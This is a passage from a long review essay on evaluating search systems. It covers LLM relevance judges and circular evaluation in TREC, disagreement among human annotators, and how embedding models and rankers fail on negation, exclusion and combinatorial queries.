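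He had seen an extreme version in 2001, when he and two colleagues scored TREC systems after marking documents as relevant at random. The worst systems still scored badly, but so did the best. With random labels, systems scored well for returning the same documents as the others, which put the best systems at a disadvantage because they had found documents that the others missed. A language model judges relevance far better than random labelling does, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be.

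The proof also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because it shows that a better system can't score above the key, but not that it will rank below worse systems. If the judge is wrong about 10 of 100 documents, a perfect system agrees with the judge on 90. A system that is wrong about 20 other documents agrees on 70 and ranks lower, as it should. But a system that is wrong about the judge's 10 and 5 more agrees on 95 and ranks above the perfect one. The ceiling distorts rankings when systems share the judge's mistakes or become about as accurate as the judge.

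Soboroff accepts that human labels impose a ceiling too, and he regards "super-human" scores on such tests as measurement error. Meng and colleagues encountered this ceiling with Rank1. In the 2021 data, assessors had never labelled about a quarter of the passages that its smallest version placed in the top ten, and TREC scoring treats unlabelled passages as not relevant. A machine could label them in minutes, but Balog and colleagues advise against using one just to fill such gaps, since some systems would then be judged more leniently than others.

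The ceiling argument supports keeping a human reference only if the goal of search is to match human judgement. That premise is quite strong for TREC assessors, who write the questions themselves, and weaker for hired labellers.

Defenders of machine judging can answer that the judge may be better than the systems it grades. Faggioli and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen: the judge might have more information, or it might need too much computing power to run as a search engine. Soboroff accepts the first. A model trained on human labels for the same queries has information that the competing systems lack and can usefully grade them, but people must first label documents for those queries. The second fails when people use such a model to reorder a short list of results, which is now common.

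Another answer is to keep the machine's labels and correct them with a smaller set of human ones. Han and Kim cite a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that this correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed when the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates.

### Systems that contain the judge

Clarke and Dietz first reanalysed the TREC 2024 results, in which they count 75 systems. Any judge can tell a very bad system from a good one, so weak entries raise tau. Without the bottom 15, tau fell from 0.89 to about 0.84. Among the 20 systems that human assessors rated highest, it was 0.51, meaning that human and machine labels gave opposite orders for roughly a quarter of pairs. The system that came first under machine labels came fifth under human ones. These differences near the top matter because researchers mostly use such tests to show that a new system beats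 the best existing ones.

Part of that drop would occur with any judge. The best systems have similar scores and there are only 27 queries, so two human assessors might also have ranked the top 20 quite differently. The 0.51 shows that the machine ranking is unreliable at the top, but without a second set of human labels, it doesn't show that a human ranking would be much better.

Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had also entered a system designed to exploit automatic judging. Broadly, it ordered its results by a language model's relevance judgements. It came 5th under machine labels and 28th under human ones.

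The main worry is honest use rather than cheating, because using a judge inside a search system can improve its results. The same team used a language model's labels to reorder the results of a standard baseline system, which rose from 9th to 4th place under human labels. Honest developers therefore have good reason to do the same, and Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if they all did. They sorted each TREC system's results by the UMBRELA labels, keeping the original order among passages with equal labels. Scores under human labels consistently improved. They then evaluated the reordered systems with the same UMBRELA labels. This evaluation is *circular* because the same labels are used both to order the results and to grade them.

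| Systems compared | Tau, original systems | Tau, after all adopt the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The negative figure means that human and machine labels disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs among the top five systems. I wouldn't conclude much from so few systems. The clearest change is across the top 60, where the share of pairs ordered differently rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top 20, the judge already performed poorly, and circularity made it only a little worse.

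Some of the fall arises because sorting every system's results by the same labels makes the systems more alike, and 27 queries may be too few to separate them. The difference in scores is harder to explain this way. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels. A developer relying on the machine labels would see almost no room for improvement when there was plenty.

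The standard safeguard is to check the judge against human labels that developers haven't seen. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) accept machine judging on roughly those terms. They ask for recent validation against real users' judgements, several measures, and evidence that the judge has not leaked into the systems it grades. The team includes both Clarke and Nick Craswell of Microsoft, who co-authored the Bing and TREC 2024 studies, so the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

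Validation of this kind works, but its results go out of date as the systems being judged change. UMBRELA would have passed a check on the original TREC systems but done much worse on the same queries once the systems had adopted it. The check has to be repeated on current systems, with new human labels, for as long as the judge is in use. Assessors also need to work independently. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer first tended to agree with it even when it was wrong, and they suggest planting false labels to see whether assessors object.

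Bing's weekly relabelling by trained assessors is a check of this sort. Dietz and colleagues describe a different arrangement at Canva, the design software company. Canva uses a language model to generate documents and queries for testing changes to its search, which has no language model in it. Those tests filter out bad changes early, and Canva then runs experiments with real users on the remaining changes.

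## The case that there is no single human reading

A third group of researchers rejects an assumption that defenders and critics of machine labels mostly share, that each text has a single human label for the machine to match. If competent people read a notice in two ways, whether a machine agrees with "the human" depends on which person the researcher asked. This group would instead record how many people read the text each way and, where possible, which people, and compare the machine with that full range of readings.

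Such disagreement got its current name from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). Dataset builders usually treat it as noise and try to minimise it, because they assume there is one correct label. Plank objects that some of it is genuine, because some tasks are subjective and some questions have several plausible answers. Aroyo and Welty had already argued against the assumption of one truth per text in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), an article on the "seven myths of human annotation".

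### Search assessors who disagree

Researchers in information retrieval found decades ago that people often disagree about which documents are relevant to a query. Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, describes an experiment in which three TREC assessors independently judged documents for each of 48 queries. The usual measure of agreement is *overlap*, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. Overlap between pairs of assessors ranged from 0.42 to 0.49. Two people who each pick 100 documents and have 63 in common would score 0.46.

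Voorhees then asked whether the choice of assessor changed which search systems looked best. With three assessors for each of 48 queries, there are 3<sup>48</sup> ways to assemble an answer key, so she ranked the systems using a sample of them. The mean Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.938, according to NIST, where she worked. Microsoft's researchers later used this figure, rounded to 0.94, as a benchmark for machine labels.

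Comparing systems requires only relative scores, as Voorhees points out in the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, so an assessor who is equally strict with every system does not distort the comparison. Lesk and Salton, who had found the same stability in an earlier study, suggested two further reasons for it: the scores are averages over many queries, and people disagree mainly about borderline documents.

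In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on newer data. Eight retrieval researchers, two per query, relabelled passages for the 43 queries of a 2019 TREC evaluation. Agreement with the original labels was poor, with average kappa across the groups of annotators ranging from 0.11 to 0.19 on the four-grade scale and from 0.28 to 0.31 when the team reduced the grades to relevant or not. Tau between system rankings still averaged 0.88 to 0.90.

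Some systems did move, and those built on large language models or trained on their output moved most. The team also scored its own annotators as if they were search engines, sorting passages by the new labels and grading the result against the original ones. The annotators scored about 0.81 out of 1, and the best current rankers score 0.78 to 0.80. Parry and colleagues suspect that a system scoring much above 0.81 would be fitting the original assessors' particular opinions. If so, the best systems have nearly reached the limit that Soboroff says human labels impose.

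### A hundred labels for each item

Search labels reflect both what the searcher wanted and what the document means. *Natural language inference* comes closer to isolating what a text means. A person reads two texts and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) collected more ratings and varied how much context the raters saw, and found that disagreements often persisted. Random mistakes would have mattered less as ratings accumulated.

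*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced a larger resource, ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets, or 464,500 labels in total. For one of those datasets, according to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), people read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each item in that dataset therefore had an intended answer, but other people still disagreed about it.

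ChaosNLI doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary text, because two of its three parts were deliberately built from items on which only three of the five original labels had agreed. But with 100 raters per item, it measures the disagreement on each item more precisely. If people in general split 55 to 45 on a question, the share among five raters will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and among 100 raters by about 5.

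### What a majority label hides

The landlord's notice exempts tenants from the cleaning fee if they gave notice before 1 March. Suppose 100 people are asked whether it requires the tenant who gave notice on 10 March to pay, and 55 say yes. The other 45 read the sentence strictly and say no. One model answers "yes" with certainty, and another gives "yes" a probability of 55%. Both models are right if they are judged by the majority label, which is "yes".

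A distance between distributions separates them. The *Manhattan distance* adds up the gaps between the human share *h* and the model's probability *m* for each label *k*:

$$d(h,m)=\sum_k |h_k-m_k|$$

The certain model scores |0.55 − 1| + |0.45 − 0| = 0.90, and the other scores 0. Work on ChaosNLI often uses the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* instead, as *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes. It compares each distribution with *a*, the average of the two:

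$$\mathrm{JSD}(h,m)=\frac12\sum_k h_k\log_2\frac{h_k}{a_k}+\frac12\sum_k m_k\log_2\frac{m_k}{a_k}$$

This runs from 0 to 1. The table adds a third model, which is certain of "no".

| Model's answer | Matches majority label | Manhattan distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 55% yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 100% no | no | 1.10 | 0.35 |

The majority label puts the two certain models at opposite extremes, but they are about equally far from what people said.

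The example also shows a weakness in the test that defenders of machine labels prefer, which is whether a machine agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Two people drawn at random from the 100 agree about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505). The model that always answers "yes" agrees with a random person 55% of the time, so it scores higher than another person would, even though it never gives the answer that 45 of the 100 people gave.

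In *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 81 adults in Beijing read literary excerpts in seven steps and rated their emotional response after each one. A typical reader's ratings of arousal, meaning how stirred up they felt, had a correlation of only 0.27 with the average of the other readers' ratings. A formula based only on the step number had a correlation of 0.47 with the group average. The formula benefits from the fact that averages are smoother than individual ratings and that excitement tends to build towards the end of an excerpt.

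GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than such a formula could. Where the group's feelings departed clearly from the usual pattern, the models got the direction right 69% to 76% of the time for pleasantness, but only 53% to 68% of the time for arousal and sense of control. However, they were predicting an average reader, and Su and colleagues warn that a model can be closer to the group average than most individuals are without reproducing how those individuals differ.

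### Tests of whether models reproduce the spread

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition of the Learning with Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions on four datasets. In one dataset, four people rated whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" they answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, which is more than two points from each of their ratings.

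Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each text, the label that each named annotator would choose, or both. The next table shows the results for distributions, where lower scores are better. The simple guess gives every text the most common distribution in the training data.

| Task | Best system | Simple guess | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in nine languages | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
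| Language inference | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Sarcasm, scale of 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Same question or not, scale of −5 to 5 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 3.35 |

The first two rows use versions of the Manhattan distance. The other two show roughly how many steps along the scale the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. For irony, 0.42 means that the best system misjudged the share of people who saw irony by 21 percentage points on average, a small gain over 26 for the simple guess. But an average of five people labelled each text, so even a perfect forecast would have missed by a fair amount.

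The large gains came on language inference and question pairs, where the same four people had labelled every item. The leading systems on those tasks also used the explanations those people had written for their labels, which probably made prediction much easier. All the annotators in the tests also appeared in the training data. The results therefore show that a model can learn the habits of particular people, but not whether it can predict the readings of people who were not in its training data.

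All three top teams predicted each annotator's labels first and then added up the predictions. The runner-up (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) showed a language model ten earlier labels from one annotator and asked how that person would label a new text. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal and that adding the annotator's demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, using the older and smaller model RoBERTa, got some benefit from adding nationality and ethnicity.

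That result is discouraging for the cheaper method of giving a model a *persona*, a short description of the person it should imitate. Mohtadi and Mackenzie (2026) tried this with relevance labels in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents of state testing, one persona was a single parent whose child was stressed by exams. Another was a nightclub interior designer, deliberately mismatched to the query.

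Every persona lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human assessors. The largest improvement in the study came from giving Qwen2.5-72B mismatched personas, which raised its agreement by 0.039 on a version of kappa that penalises big misses more. Personas seem to work by making a model stricter or more lenient. If they worked by supplying a relevant point of view, the mismatched ones should have done worst. Personas affected the smallest models most, and with Llama 3.1 8B they moved one search system 32 places in the ranking.

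Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, gave language models personality traits. Models told to be disagreeable matched human labels best. DeepSeek-V3's kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.275 to 0.308 on one collection. Language models often overrate documents, so a disagreeable persona may simply correct for that.

Both studies compare each persona with a single set of human labels, so neither tests whether a group of personas disagrees the way a group of people does. Mohtadi and Mackenzie cite three other studies that found personas do not reliably reproduce human diversity. The models in both experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and a newer model might imitate people better, but the evidence so far does not justify replacing twenty readers with twenty personas.

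### Real differences, slips and vague instructions

The case for keeping every reading is weaker if many disagreements are just mistakes. Some certainly are. An assessor who carelessly contradicts her own earlier label hasn't shown that the text has a second reading.

One way to tell slips from real differences in reading is to ask annotators to explain their labels. The language inference data in the competition came from VariErr, where four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. A label was probably a slip if the annotator later rejected her own explanation for it. If people who chose a different label accept the explanation, the text very likely supports both readings. One such item asks whether "yeah i can believe that" implies "I agree with what you said". Two annotators said it did and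 two chose neutral, and both answers are easy to justify.

Vague instructions cause disagreements about how to grade a text that look like disagreements about what it means. In a pilot for the study by Parry and colleagues, the new annotators gave the top grade to 11.8% of passages, compared with 1.5% in the original labels. They said they were unsure what separated a relevant passage from a highly relevant one. In the main study, one passage about goldfish referred to the fish only as "it" or "they". Some annotators counted passages like that as answers and others did not, because no rule covered them. Adding a sentence to the guidelines would fix both problems.

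Other cases are harder to classify. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one annotator imagined a patient's brother or sister wondering about the future. The other, imagining someone with medical knowledge who only needed the link between the two conditions, rejected almost every passage. Both readings are reasonable, but the real searcher presumably had one purpose in mind. In search, a single right reading may exist even when no assessor can know it, and labels differ because assessors lack information about the searcher. The landlord's notice is different because people would still disagree about what the sentence implies even if a tenant explained her situation completely.

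Writing down the purpose doesn't remove all the disagreement either. Parry and colleagues had annotators relabel three queries using a fixed description of what the searcher wanted. Agreement was still 79% higher on the medium-difficulty query than on the hardest one. They attribute this gap to ambiguous wording in the queries, though three queries are too few to establish that.

### When an institution has to choose

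The practical objection is that institutions have to act on one reading. A landlord either charges the fee or doesn't, a content moderator removes a post or leaves it up, and a search engine has to put some result first. If 55% of readers answer "yes", the institution still has to treat the answer as "yes", so measuring the whole distribution seems like unnecessary work.

Researchers who keep the distribution can reply that a single decision does not require a single label. Splits of 55 to 45 and 95 to 5 produce the same majority label, but they should be treated differently. A housing office could charge late tenants only if at least two-thirds of readers think the notice requires it, and send other cases to a person for review. It could also rewrite the notice. Courts in many countries interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, which they can do only if they know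 the term is ambiguous. Keeping only the majority label discards that information before anyone makes the decision.

Extra readers are worth paying for mainly when a decision depends on what one particular text means. A hundred labels per text is affordable for a notice that goes to thousands of tenants, but not for every post on a social network. For ranking search systems, Voorhees's result suggests that one careful assessor per query is usually enough, at least until the systems come close to human performance. The readers also need to come from the text's audience, since a hundred crowd workers may divide differently from a hundred tenants. Even then, a count of readers cannot show who is correct, and the 45 who read the landlord's sentence strictly have the stronger logical argument.

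## Do search systems notice changes of meaning?

People may disagree about whether the landlord's notice makes late tenants pay the cleaning fee, but no competent reader would confuse it with a notice that charges early tenants. The two notices differ only by the words "do not". If a search system treats them as interchangeable, human disagreement about the first notice can't explain the result. Changes like this are therefore a fairly clean test of whether embedding models and rankers respond to meaning or mainly to topic and shared words.

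Mistakes of this kind have reached the public. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) reproduces a Google result for a search on what to do about a seizure. The result listed holding the person down and putting something in their mouth, which Google had taken from a University of Utah page about what *not* to do.

### One "not" between two documents

NevIR tests for this mistake. In the landlord example, document 1 would be the original notice and document 2 the version without "do not". Query 1 would be "Which tenants are exempt from the cleaning fee?" and query 2 "Which tenants must pay the cleaning fee?" The answer to both is "those who gave notice before 1 March", but only document 1 supports it for query 1 and only document 2 supports it for query 2. A ranker gets credit for the pair only if it puts the right document first for both queries. Random guessing is right half the time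 on each query, so it gets both right 25% of the time (½ × ½).

The real test has 2,556 pairs of paragraphs, each about 113 words long. In one pair, the first paragraph says stainless steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", and the second says it replaced nickel there too. Crowd workers wrote the queries and were not allowed to use any word that appeared in only one of the two paragraphs, so matching words would not help much.

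For an embedding model whose vectors all have length 1, passing means satisfying two conditions at once:

$$q_1\cdot(d_1-d_2)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad q_2\cdot(d_1-d_2)<0$$

For a pair to score, the difference between the two document vectors has to point towards one query and away from the other. If the model places the queries close together because they share a topic, the dot products of this difference with each query will usually have the same sign, so the same document comes first for both queries and the pair scores zero. Random ranking would score 25% on average, so a result far below that means that the model consistently ranks the documents in the same order despite the negation.

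Most of the models in the 2023 study scored far below 25%. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) got nearly the same results for those models in *Reproducing NevIR* and then tested newer ones.

| Type of model | Best in 2023 | Best newcomer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 11.1% | 39.0% (GritLM-7B) |
| One vector per token | 19.7% | none tested |
| Cross-encoder | 50.6% | 65.2% (Jina reranker v2) |
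| Language model that sees both documents | none tested | 77.3% (o3-mini) |

GritLM is an outlier among the embedding models. The next best, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, got 22.6%. Among language models, GPT-4o got 70.1% but the small Qwen2-1.5B got only 11.4%, so being a language model does not guarantee a high score. The large language models also had an advantage because they were given both documents in one prompt and could compare them, whereas the embedding models and cross-encoders scored each document separately.

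The human score is 100%, but it comes from three people who each did the same sample of ten pairs. A reader as good as o3-mini would get ten out of ten about 8% of the time. People are very probably better than o3-mini at this, though the size of the gap is uncertain. Some of the remaining errors are not really about negation. For example, GPT-4o and o3-mini both failed on a query about whether an event was officially organised, where the documents differed over "formal" and "informal" exhibitions. o3-mini dates from early 2025, and I expect current models to score higher.

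Training on NevIR's own examples raises scores to about 50% for an embedding model and 75% for a cross-encoder, but makes ordinary search somewhat worse. In tests by van den Elsen and colleagues, the version of an embedding model that did best on negation scored 0.06 on ordinary queries, on a scale where 1 means that the right passage always comes first. It had stopped matching names properly and returned passages about other famous people. A compromise version scored 0.20 on ordinary queries and only about one point lower on negation.

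### Searching for one thing but not another

The negation can also be in the query, as in "What other sci-fi movies (besides Avengers: Endgame) were released in 2019?" *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests search models on 3,452 such queries. ChatGPT drafted each query from two related documents, one that answered it and one about the thing to exclude, and 17 workers corrected the drafts. The models in the main comparison ranked the right document above the excluded one between 51% and 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Zhang and colleagues put human performance at 100%, but that score was nearly guaranteed because the workers rewrote or threw out queries that didn't fit.

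ColBERT, one of the weaker models here, shows how naming an unwanted thing in a query can make a search return it. It keeps a separate vector for every token, finds each query token's best match in the document and adds up the match scores. When a query excluded the Decemberists, the band's name strongly matched the document about them. The word "excluding" matched almost nothing, so it did little to lower the score.

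The problem persists in embedding models that people still use. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, ran the same queries against all 90,406 documents in the collection. They also tried a correction. GPT-4o mini reads the query and writes a second one, *q*<sub>trap</sub>, that names only the excluded thing. For a query about the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport", the second query is just "Dayton International Airport". Each document's new score is

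$$S(d)=s(d,q)-\beta\,s(d,q_{\text{trap}})$$

where *s* is the similarity score, rescaled so that the two terms are comparable, and β sets the size of the penalty.

| Embedding model | Answer in top 5 | Excluded document in top 5 | Excluded document in top 5, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 94% | 89% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 94% | 73% | 39% |
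| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 94% | 74% | 43% |

With the penalty, the answer was still in the top five for 93% or 94% of queries. A much heavier penalty (β = 1) removed almost all the excluded documents but also some answers, typically ones that mention the excluded thing in passing, such as a film's page that lists an unwanted actor.

The "top 5" measure is harsher than the one Zhang and colleagues used, because the search must return five documents and the excluded one is often the second most closely related in the collection. A person looking for the answer might not mind seeing the excluded document in fourth place. But if a language model writes a paragraph from the top five, its input will include that document about three times in four, or more.

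Most of these models also seem to learn negation and exclusion separately. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained models on one test, only the cross-encoder improved on the other. The other three kinds of model had probably learned the patterns of one dataset rather than the meaning of "not".

### What a single vector can return

More training might fix these problems, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that no amount of training would remove one limit of embedding-based search. For vectors of a given size, some combinations of documents can never be the top results together, whatever the query.

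This is easy to see with vectors of two numbers. If they have length 1, they are points on a circle. A query is also a point on the circle, and the search returns the two notices nearest to it. If there are four notices, at north, east, south and west, the search can return north and east, or east and south, but never north and south, because east or west is always nearer to the query than one of them. The search can return four of the six possible pairs. With 46 notices, it can return only 46 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Moving the notices changes which pairs it can return but not how many. More numbers per vector would make more pairs possible, and the question is how many numbers a search system needs.

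Suppose there are *n* documents, the search returns *k* of them, and every possible set of *k* should be the result of some query. Suppose also that the lowest-scoring wanted document must beat the highest-scoring unwanted one by at least 2γ, so that small errors don't change the result. Then the vector's length *d* must satisfy

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

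The left side of the first inequality is the number of possible sets, each of which needs its own query vector. For any two sets, the first contains a document *i* that the second lacks, and the second contains a document *j* that the first lacks. The first set's query must score *i* above *j* by 2γ, and the second's must score *j* above *i* by 2γ, so the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. The right side is the volume of the large ball divided by the volume of a small one.

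When γ is 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, a search system needs at least 52 numbers per vector to be able to return any set of 10 documents from a million. It needs at least 425 for any set of 100, and at least 3,296 for any set of 1,000. Most embeddings for web search have fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096. When the team adjusted vectors directly to fit small test cases, with no language involved, the vectors needed several times more numbers than the theoretical minimum.

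I think the theorem is correct but easy to overrate. There are about 10<sup>53</sup> ways to choose 10 documents from a million, and nobody will want most of them. The theorem also doesn't cover searches where a few mistakes are acceptable. It matters more as people write queries with many conditions, since each "and", "or" and "not" can select a set of documents that have little else in common.

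The team also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. The answers all come from the same 46 people, paired in nearly every possible way. The task is simple for a person with enough time, but the embedding models, which included Gemini Embeddings and Qwen3, found less than 20% of the right profiles in their top 100 results. Even when the collection held only those 46 people, the best model found under 60% of the right profiles in its top two results.

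The theorem doesn't explain this failure, though. By directly adjusting the vectors, the team fitted the 46-person version into 12 numbers per vector, and the models' vectors have 1,024 to 4,096. Weller and colleagues accept that something else must be wrong. Unfamiliar material isn't the only cause, because training a model on similar profiles with different likes raised the share of answers in its top ten from nearly zero to only 2.8%. My guess is that the cause is closer to the one behind NevIR. All the profiles are on the same topic, and the query depends on one detail among dozens in a single vector.

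BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, whose queries repeat the profiles' exact words. When the team replaced words in the small collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models.

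### Short, early and literal

If an embedding model misses the detail that a query depends on, other features of the document must be deciding its score. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, looked for these features with 250 factual queries per test, such as "Which country is Wonyong Sung a citizen of?" (A *dense retriever* is an embedding model used for search.) For each query they made two documents that both contained the answer but differed in one respect. The models gave higher scores to

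- the answer sentence alone than to the same sentence followed by the rest of its article
- documents with the answer sentence at the start rather than further down
- documents that spelled a name exactly as the query did, such as "Seyhun" rather than "Houshang Seyhoun"
- documents that repeated the name more often.

Some of these preferences are harmless or even sensible. Someone who wants to know a man's nationality may prefer one sentence to a page. The preferences become a problem when they outweigh the answer itself, so the team tested for this with pairs of documents. One document gave the subject's name twice, then a sentence that mentioned the subject but did not answer the query. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. For a query about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document stated that the game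 got mixed reviews. The second stated that Ubisoft published it, surrounded by text about a town in Nigeria.

A person looking for the publisher would choose the second document, even if it looks odd. Six standard retrievers chose it between 0.4% and 2.4% of the time. ColBERT chose it 7.6% of the time, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model, chose it 8.0% of the time.

Few real documents look like either of these, so the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary searches fail. They are more relevant to pages written to be found by search systems. When the team added a false answer to the first document, the retrievers ranked it above the document with the true answer every time. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the document with the true answer, but did worse with the false document than with no document.

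### A preference for machine-written text

Search systems can rank a page differently after a language model rewrites it, even if its meaning stays the same. Several studies from 2024 reported that neural retrievers rank the rewritten version higher, an effect known as *source bias*. One explanation was that retrievers resemble language models in design. Another was that retrievers give higher rankings to predictable text, which language models tend to produce. If either were right, source bias would be hard to avoid in any search system that uses embeddings.

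Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared retrievers before and after training on labelled queries, using two collections with matching human and machine versions of each text. Before that training, the retrievers had no consistent preference for machine-written text. Training them on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with relevant passages marked, shifted the rankings towards machine-written text in every setting tested. Training on machine-written text produced a strong preference for it.

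*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that retrievers' preference for machine-written text comes from their training data. Relevant passages in that data differ from irrelevant ones in style as well as content, so a retriever can learn to use style as a shortcut. Machine-written text has more of the style that retrievers learn to favour. This explanation would also fit the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, in which Gemini, a general language model acting as a judge, showed no preference for rewritten passages.

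Many retrievers do have this preference, but it seems to come from their training data, which developers can change. MS MARCO is a very common training set, so plenty of search systems may already have the problem. It is less clear whether searchers are worse off, since they too might find a tidy rewrite easier to use than the original, but the person who wrote the original loses out in either case.

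### Experts' maps of policy statements

The tests so far have a right answer, but people often use embeddings for looser tasks, such as sorting thousands of survey responses into themes, where what counts as similar depends on who is asking. HUME found that people and the best embedding models did about equally well on standard tasks, but it scored both against the datasets' existing labels. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026) instead let the people who would use the results decide what counted as right.

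Six experts, five of them from a Danish think tank, spent half a day arranging statements about policy problems on a large canvas. Each round had 20 statements, and the experts put similar ones close together. Two people arranged the same set independently. A second panel of six doctoral students did the same online with descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI. The researchers then took the statements three at a time and asked which of two was nearer to the third, on each expert's canvas and in each of 32 embedding models. Since guessing would match half the time, they measured agreement as

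$$\alpha = 2P-1$$

where *P* is the share of comparisons on which two readers agree. They left out near-ties on the canvas and averaged the results over several definitions of a near-tie.

Measured by α, the best embedding model's agreement with the experts was 18.2 points lower than the experts' agreement with each other on Danish welfare policy, 26.9 points lower on responsible AI and 16.1 points lower on the US data. The gaps in plain percentage agreement are half as large because of how α is calculated. On responsible AI, for example, the experts agreed with each other on roughly 82% of comparisons, and the best model agreed with them on roughly 69%. Rewording the models' instructions, including adding context about the data, raised α by at most 8 points.

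The best-performing model tended to separate statements about the same problem and group statements about different ones. The experts put a complaint that central regulation leaves municipalities too little freedom close to "It takes too long to revise the Budget Law", which they see as central regulation. The model put the complaint closer to "social inequality and polarisation". It also grouped statements about people using AI to deceive, AI repeating old stereotypes and the difficulty of checking what AI produces. All three are about harm from AI, but they call for different policies.

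Part of the gap comes from the set-up. Each expert saw 20 statements at once and could adjust to the mix, while the models processed each statement alone. The experts were also colleagues at one think tank and share a way of seeing things that other experts might not, so the results measure agreement with that group rather than with people in general. The researchers made a single fixed map from all the experts' layouts, and it matched the experts better than any embedding did, by 13.5 to 29.9 points. This suggests that a fixed map can in principle do better than the embeddings did, although this one was tested on the same judgements it was made from.

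The most useful finding for anyone choosing a model may be that the best one here ranked only 14th on the Danish part of the standard leaderboard. The experts' ranking of models was also much better than the leaderboard at predicting which models would group the Danish statements as the experts did. This is a little circular, since the groups came from the same canvases as the ranking, but checking models with six colleagues takes only an afternoon, which is little effort before sorting thousands of documents.

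Small differences in wording also cause problems. People usually take "the classes were small" to mean that each class was small. *Plural Interpretive Biases* (Ren, 2025) compared 40 such sentences with versions that added "each" or "together". On average, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large placed the "each" versions only about 0.01 closer to the originals than the "together" versions, and it ranked the sentences very differently from people. Adding a word changes more than the meaning, so this is weaker evidence than the experts' maps.

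### What language-model rankers can repair

Rankers built on large language models have clearly reduced some of these failures. They do best on NevIR, and van den Elsen and colleagues found that only these rankers and cross-encoders did reasonably well on both negation and exclusion. Weller, Boratko and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all the profiles and all 1,000 queries from the 46-person version of LIMIT in one prompt, and it answered every query correctly.

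But most search systems use these models only to reorder a short list produced by a method that needs less computation. That works for negation, because an embedding model gives two nearly identical notices nearly identical scores, so both will usually reach the ranker. It should also work for exclusion, because the answer is already in the top five about 94% of the time and the ranker only has to move the unwanted document down.

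A ranker that reads only the top 100 profiles can't work on the full version of LIMIT, because the embedding models left more than 80% of the right profiles out of that 100. A page with its answer in the middle would also be left out if enough short pages repeated the name in the query. A better ranker wouldn't help in either case. Running a keyword search alongside the embedding model would recover most of the LIMIT profiles, at least for people who search with the same words as the text.

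## Do good averages hide disagreement on single texts?

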